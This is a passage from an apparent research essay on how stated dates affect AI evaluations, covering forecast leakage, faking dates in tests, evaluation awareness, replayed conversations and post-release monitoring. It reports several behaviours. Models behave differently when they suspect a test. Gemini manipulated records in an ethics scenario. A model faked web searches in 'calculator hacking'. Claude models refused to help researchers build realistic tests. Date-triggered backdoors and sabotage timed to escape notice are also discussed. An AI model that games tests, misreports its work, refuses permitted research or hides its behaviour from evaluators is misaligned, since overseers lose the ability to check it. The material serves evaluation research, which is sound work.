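Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became known after the stated date and 0 otherwise. The weight φᵢ is a Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast's score from adding claim i, taken over every possible order of adding the claims. If three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is too recent, leakage is 30%.

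The table shows results on 1,942 questions whose answers the models could have known. Each cell gives leakage, then accuracy, which is 100 × (1 − Brier score).

| Model | Date in the prompt only | Date-limited search | Search with claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% / 80.5 | 13.1% / 85.4 | 1.8% / 83.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% / 86.8 | 8.9% / 87.8 | 1.0% / 87.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% / 83.9 | 4.7% / 84.2 | 0.8% / 83.9 |

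Adding date-limited search increased leakage in every model. The checks removed 83% to 89% of it and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. On another 827 questions, whose outcomes came after every model's cutoff, leakage with date-limited search was 17% to 19%. The models could not have remembered these outcomes, so the leaks must have come from the retrieved pages.

How much the checks lower a model's score depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B rank shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. It scored 0.704 with only the date in the prompt and 0.613 with search and claim checks; random ranking gives 0.5. On US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is older than the decision, the checks made almost no difference (0.815 and 0.818).

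These leakage figures are probably too low, because the measure covers only the claims a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later knowledge even when the reasoning contains none. Zhang and colleagues state that no unchecked knowledge can influence the final forecast, but a model still writes that forecast, and its weights still contain whatever it learned. They acknowledge elsewhere that the leaked information is blocked rather than removed. Leakage in the share-ranking test was still 12.2% after the checks.

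### Following an instruction without believing the date

All these studies measure whether later knowledge affects a model's answers, not whether the model believes the stated date. A model could leave out later knowledge without believing the date, just as a historian can argue as if it were 1938 and leave out the war. Llama 3.3 may be doing something similar when it denies that a battle occurred. The researchers kept only events that the model could date correctly, so it could compare each event's date with the stated one to decide which events to deny. A model that did believe the date might still forecast too well, because its later training would affect the probabilities it gives to different outcomes.

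The prompts themselves make it unlikely that a model believes the earlier date. Gao and colleagues told models to ignore later events even if they seemed obvious, an instruction that makes sense only if those events have happened. A model that recognises a backtest can also use that knowledge to work out answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows someone is scoring it in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because the question could be settled by then only if she had died. A prompted cutoff is therefore closer to a request to play a role than to an attempt to deceive the model, and a model's success at following one is weak evidence that a plain date line would convince it.

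Asking a model to act as if it were 2023 may not affect a backdoor triggered by the model's own estimate of the date. The model could give every answer that suits 2023 while its behavior still depended on an estimate of 2026. Similarly, when a prompt states another year, a model's verb tenses can still fit a date near its training cutoff.

The 52% figure comes from simulated ignorance, where the model has to suppress what it knows about events before its cutoff. It does not apply to most tests for date-dependent behaviour. A tester who wants to see how a model will behave after release gives it a later date, so it has nothing to suppress. The same is true when someone investigates a released model by restoring a date from its pre-release testing, as long as that date falls after the cutoff.

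In both cases, search can still reveal that the stated date is false. If the investigator restores the old date but leaves search on, the model can find news from after that date. If the stated date is in the future, searches find nothing from the months before it, and the model could notice the missing news, just as a forecaster can learn from a timeline that lists no war. Murphy's filter could help with the restored date by removing pages, but it cannot supply news that nobody has written yet.

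The finding about written reasoning also applies to these tests, so even if a model never questions the date in its reasoning, the tester doesn't know whether it accepted the date. Li and colleagues detected leaked knowledge by comparing forecasts made under simulated ignorance with forecasts made under true ignorance. A similar test of behavior would run the same tasks on the same weights twice, first under a false date and again when that date arrives. If the model behaves differently the second time, the false date was a poor substitute for the real one.

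## Building tests that look like real use at a real date

An evaluator can change a test's stated date by editing one line, but making the rest of the test match takes far more work. In a coding task, the file timestamps, edit history and software versions all have to fit the date, as do the emails and invoices in an office task. If the model can search the web, the search results have to fit too.

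This suggests that a date is hard to fake, because a single contradiction can expose it. The difficulty depends on which date the evaluator chooses, how much evidence about the date the task contains, and whether the model can check that evidence.

### Past dates and future dates

Suppose a developer is testing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, shortly before its release. Its training data end in May 2026. The developer could give the model a date in any of three periods.

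| Stated date | Source of the news, files and software | What the model may know about later events |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data end | Real material | Some of what happened next |
| Between the end of the data and the day of the test | Real material | Nothing |
| After the day of the test | Somebody has to invent it | Nothing |

To simulate a date before the cutoff, an evaluator can use archived news and old software, but the model's knowledge of later events can affect its behaviour, as it does in backtests of forecasts. To test how the model will behave in 2027, a developer has to invent the evidence of the date. The weeks between the cutoff and the test avoid both problems. For Claude Opus 5, that period lasted only about two months, all of it before the release.

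The risk of a slip grows with the amount of evidence. Suppose a test contains k dated items, the evaluator gets each one wrong with probability e, and the model notices any given error with probability r. If all of these are independent,

probability that the model notices no error = (1 − e·r)^k

The table uses an error rate of 2%.

| Dated items | Model notices every error | Model notices one error in ten |
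|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% |

An attentive model will probably find an error among 500 items, even if the evaluator was careful. But models miss errors, including large ones. In the Google DeepMind test described earlier, Gemini 3 noticed a two-hour mismatch between timestamps but did not mention that the year was impossible. Real environments also contain wrong dates, because people copy old files and some computer clocks are set wrong. A contradiction therefore makes it more likely that the model is being tested, but does not prove it.

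### What a model can check

Without outside access, a model whose training data end in May 2026 cannot check whether a headline from 2027 is real. It can judge only whether the headline is plausible and fits the rest of the prompt. Evaluators therefore don't need to predict 2027 correctly. If a program gets a new version every year, they can invent the next version number, and the model can't find out that the real one was different.

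Search removes this advantage because it returns pages from the actual present. A provider can also spoil the test by adding the true date on its own servers, since the model then receives two current dates.

Much ordinary use contains almost no evidence of the date. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models, which volunteers agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and found that roughly 67% had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. An evaluator can put any date above a greeting without contradicting it.

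Agentic work, in which a model acts through tools, is much harder to fake than a short chat. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), and many of the results depend on files or services outside the conversation. The argument that time is hard to fake is therefore strong for long agentic tasks and weak for short chats.

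### Real coding tasks in a simulated environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well a simulated environment can pass for real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company.

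The researchers built their test environment on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the result of every tool call the tested model makes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played this part throughout. In its basic form, Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and its way of managing a conversation.

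To check the result against real use, the researchers reconstructed sessions from their own institute's logged use of Claude Code. They had a language model summarise the task in each session, then ran those tasks in the simulated environment. Because the real and simulated sessions covered the same kinds of task, a model that could tell them apart had to be relying on the environment. The researchers also ran their sabotage scenarios, which differ from the institute's ordinary work in both task and environment.

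Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways:

- Prompted awareness is the ability to recognise a test when asked. In one version, the model saw two transcripts in random order and chose the one more likely to be a test. In the other, the researchers loaded a single transcript into the model's context and asked whether it came from a test.
- Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions testing without being asked. Another model searched the transcripts for such remarks, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

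With ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use. Most scored below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two transcripts, and the best, the early Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. The report's summary describes all the models as near chance, but these comparisons did not include GPT-5. The copied tools also made a difference on the sabotage scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved environment less test-like than basic Petri 74% of the time.

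The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests. In their reasoning, models often described the situation as more sensitive and higher-stakes than the real sessions. A better environment cannot fix this, because models can recognise the test from the task itself. Souly and colleagues accept that some of this may be unavoidable when a test concerns work that people do not yet give to models.

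The two newest Claude models also mentioned testing unprompted across these scenarios.

| Model | Mentions testing, without reasoning | Mentions testing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These counts include passing and hypothetical remarks, and models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

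They found no confirmed sabotage, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping notice, or in response to a trigger they did not test. The study did not vary dates, so a later date could be such a trigger.

The near-chance result is weak evidence about dates in particular. A summary of a coding task keeps the assignment but loses most of its timestamps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to make up file listings and command output, including any dates in them. The judging models may have found those dates realistic or ignored them.

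The researchers also report that some models unexpectedly refused to help build realistic tests. When one researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered. The early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

### Replaying real conversations

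Reusing a recorded conversation preserves more evidence of its date than summarising it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a real conversation with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. The names, products and news in the conversation are consistent because they all come from the same real exchange.

The researchers compared GPT-5.2 transcripts from real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade its work.

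| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier flagged replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It identified traditional tests largely by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

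This is the best result of its kind, but it covers only one reply in each ChatGPT conversation. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files and use through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A model is most likely to encounter timestamps and version numbers in these excluded settings.

They studied coding separately, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. An unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems, so another model, GPT-5.4, simulated the results of its tool calls. The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

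- the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result
- the codebase as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet added to its recorded history
- a database of results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A judge then saw the real and simulated endings of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so a different model might have noticed more.

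The time-matched codebase solves much of the date problem because its files and history come from the right moment. Network access could bring some of the problem back, since a service that returns its current contents will include later dates if months have passed since the recording.

### Why recordings age

A recorded conversation stays consistent with itself, but it becomes a worse test for each new model. If an evaluator replays a conversation from December 2025 with Claude Opus 5, the model's training data, which run to May 2026, may cover events after the conversation. The original conversation also could not have taken place with this model. Keeping the original date in the system prompt gives the model a date before its training cutoff, while replacing it with today's date creates a conflict with any dates in the conversation.

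People's requests to models also change. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Those from WildChat, whose conversations were two to three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44, which is surprisingly good for data that old.

WildChat was a much worse guide to behaviour connected with agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll put six kinds of misbehaviour in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The dataset's age is only part of the reason, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and would be a poor guide to tool use even if it were new.

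In OpenAI's own data, which allow a cleaner comparison, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour changed more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may be the best ones to replay, though they add that updates to the system prompt in that period could explain some of the variation. Either way, evaluators who build tests from recorded conversations have to keep replacing the recordings.

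### Telling a model that it is in real use

An easier approach is to state in the system prompt that the model is deployed. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, tested how well this works. They had GPT-5 write passages in the style of AI researchers, with technical terms and citations, and in the style of ordinary users. They paired the passages at random with programming questions and asked several models whether they were being evaluated or talking to a real user.

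When the system prompt stated that the models were deployed, they still classified the interaction as an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the writing style. The rates were similar or higher when the system prompt was empty. The researchers' writing style raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with the ordinary style.

In a separate comparison with 240 prompts, the versions of three models that reason at length classified the interaction as an evaluation more often than the ordinary versions did, by 9.3 to 30.8 points. The system prompt stated that the model was helping a real user in normal operation.

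Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that models have an innate awareness of evaluation, but the result better supports a weaker claim. The models really were in an experiment, so some of their suspicion was correct. The question also raised the possibility of a test, and a passage about cryptography followed by an unrelated programming question may look odd to anyone. Other work suggests that models are fairly good at this judgement but lean towards suspicion. Nadeau, in *AI pulls back the curtain*, puts their accuracy at about 75% when researchers ask them directly. A study by the MATS program and Apollo Research, reported by The Decoder, found that models tend to overestimate the chance that they are being tested.

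A false date line is the same sort of unsupported statement, so a model may not accept it. But Baek and colleagues varied the writing style, not the date, so their percentages can't be applied to false dates.

### What suspicion does to behaviour

Evaluators usually worry that a model that suspects it is being tested will behave too well, and there is good evidence that some models do. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after it recognised a test. Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased some bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on other tests, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

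*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes another experiment, in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed the parts that mentioned evaluation, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning where it had been absent. Because the researchers made the change themselves, this is better evidence of cause than comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't.

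Gemini does not fit this pattern. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested it on three public test sets. In one scenario, it had to complete patient records before an audit, although some data were missing. In another, it could blackmail an executive who was about to delete it. When Gemini clearly treated the scenario as contrived in its reasoning, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

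This average hides the opposite effects described earlier. Gemini behaved better when it suspected a safety test and worse when it thought it was in a puzzle or simulation. In some runs, it made both interpretations. In one of these, it identified an ethics test, manipulated the data anyway and called the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle". The team found that Gemini's interpretation was associated with its actions, but did not show that it caused them.

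An evaluator who makes a mistake when faking the date cannot correct for it by assuming the model will behave better than usual. The mistake might make one model cautious and lead another to treat the whole test as a game.

### Whether models name the date

Suspicion of being tested is common in recent models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant "and not always verbalized". Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The notes in *Evaluation Awareness* report an increase of about 30% from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, with clear cases mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

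A limited search of system cards and audit reports from 2026 found no case in which a model named a date as its reason for suspecting a test, though such cases may well exist. The nearest examples both come from Gemini 3. A 2025 safety report includes its remark about mismatched timestamps, and in reasoning that a user published in February 2026, it treated the true date as a sign of testing.

The reasons researchers do report mostly concern the task, such as its high stakes or its resemblance to an exam. Dates may matter less than the argument about faking time suggests, or few tests may have stated a false date, or models may notice the date without mentioning it. An evaluator could find out by running the same replayed tasks with consistent and inconsistent dates and comparing what the models do and say.

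### Testing at the true date, before and after release

The evaluator can avoid faking the time by using the true date. Every timestamp then agrees with the date line, and search can stay on. But a test run this way before release cannot reveal behaviour that begins at a later date.

Repeating the test after release solves that problem, because the weights are the same and the date really is later, so nobody has to invent evidence of it. If the model starts to write unsafe code in January 2027, a monthly test will find this within weeks, as long as the tasks bring out the behaviour and the model doesn't behave differently because it detects a test. Evaluators need new tasks as the old ones become dated, but they should also keep some of the originals, since a changed result on new tasks could come from either the date or the tasks.

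The remaining option is to monitor real use, where there is no test to recognise. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. They took real conversations from 7 to 21 days after release and scored them with the same automated graders they had used on replayed ones.

Replayed conversations were useful but fallible in this comparison. They predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content across three releases, while a traditional set of difficult prompts predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Their worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate, revealed only by measurement after release, was 35.2, about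 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the real service.

A check that ends three weeks after release would still miss behaviour that starts six months later, so watching has to continue for as long as people use the model. The sample can be fairly small if the behaviour is common. If it occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case among n randomly chosen conversations is

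1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of finding at least one case reaches 95% when the number of conversations sampled, n, is about 3/p, where p is the fraction of conversations in which the behaviour appears. For behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 is enough. If it appears once in 10 million, a million conversations give only about a 10% chance of finding a case. Both figures assume that the grader recognises every case.

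| Option | Do the dates agree? | Can it reveal behaviour that starts after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release under the true date | Yes | No |
| Test before release under a later, false date | Only as well as the evaluator builds them | Possibly |
| Replay recorded conversations before release | With each other, but they are all in the past | No |
| Repeat tests after release | Yes, if the tasks are recent | Yes, if recognising a test does not change the behaviour |
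| Watch real use | Yes | Yes, but users meet it first |

Watching real use also requires access to private conversations, which usually only the developer or the company running the service has. If bad behaviour rises on 1 January, the cause could be the date, an updated system prompt or a change in what people ask. To help separate these, the evaluator can run the same tasks with the same weights and system prompt, once with the new year in the date line and once with the old one. If the behaviour appears only with the new year, the date line is the trigger. If it appears with both, the cause may be other evidence of the date in the tasks, which she can then replace piece by piece.
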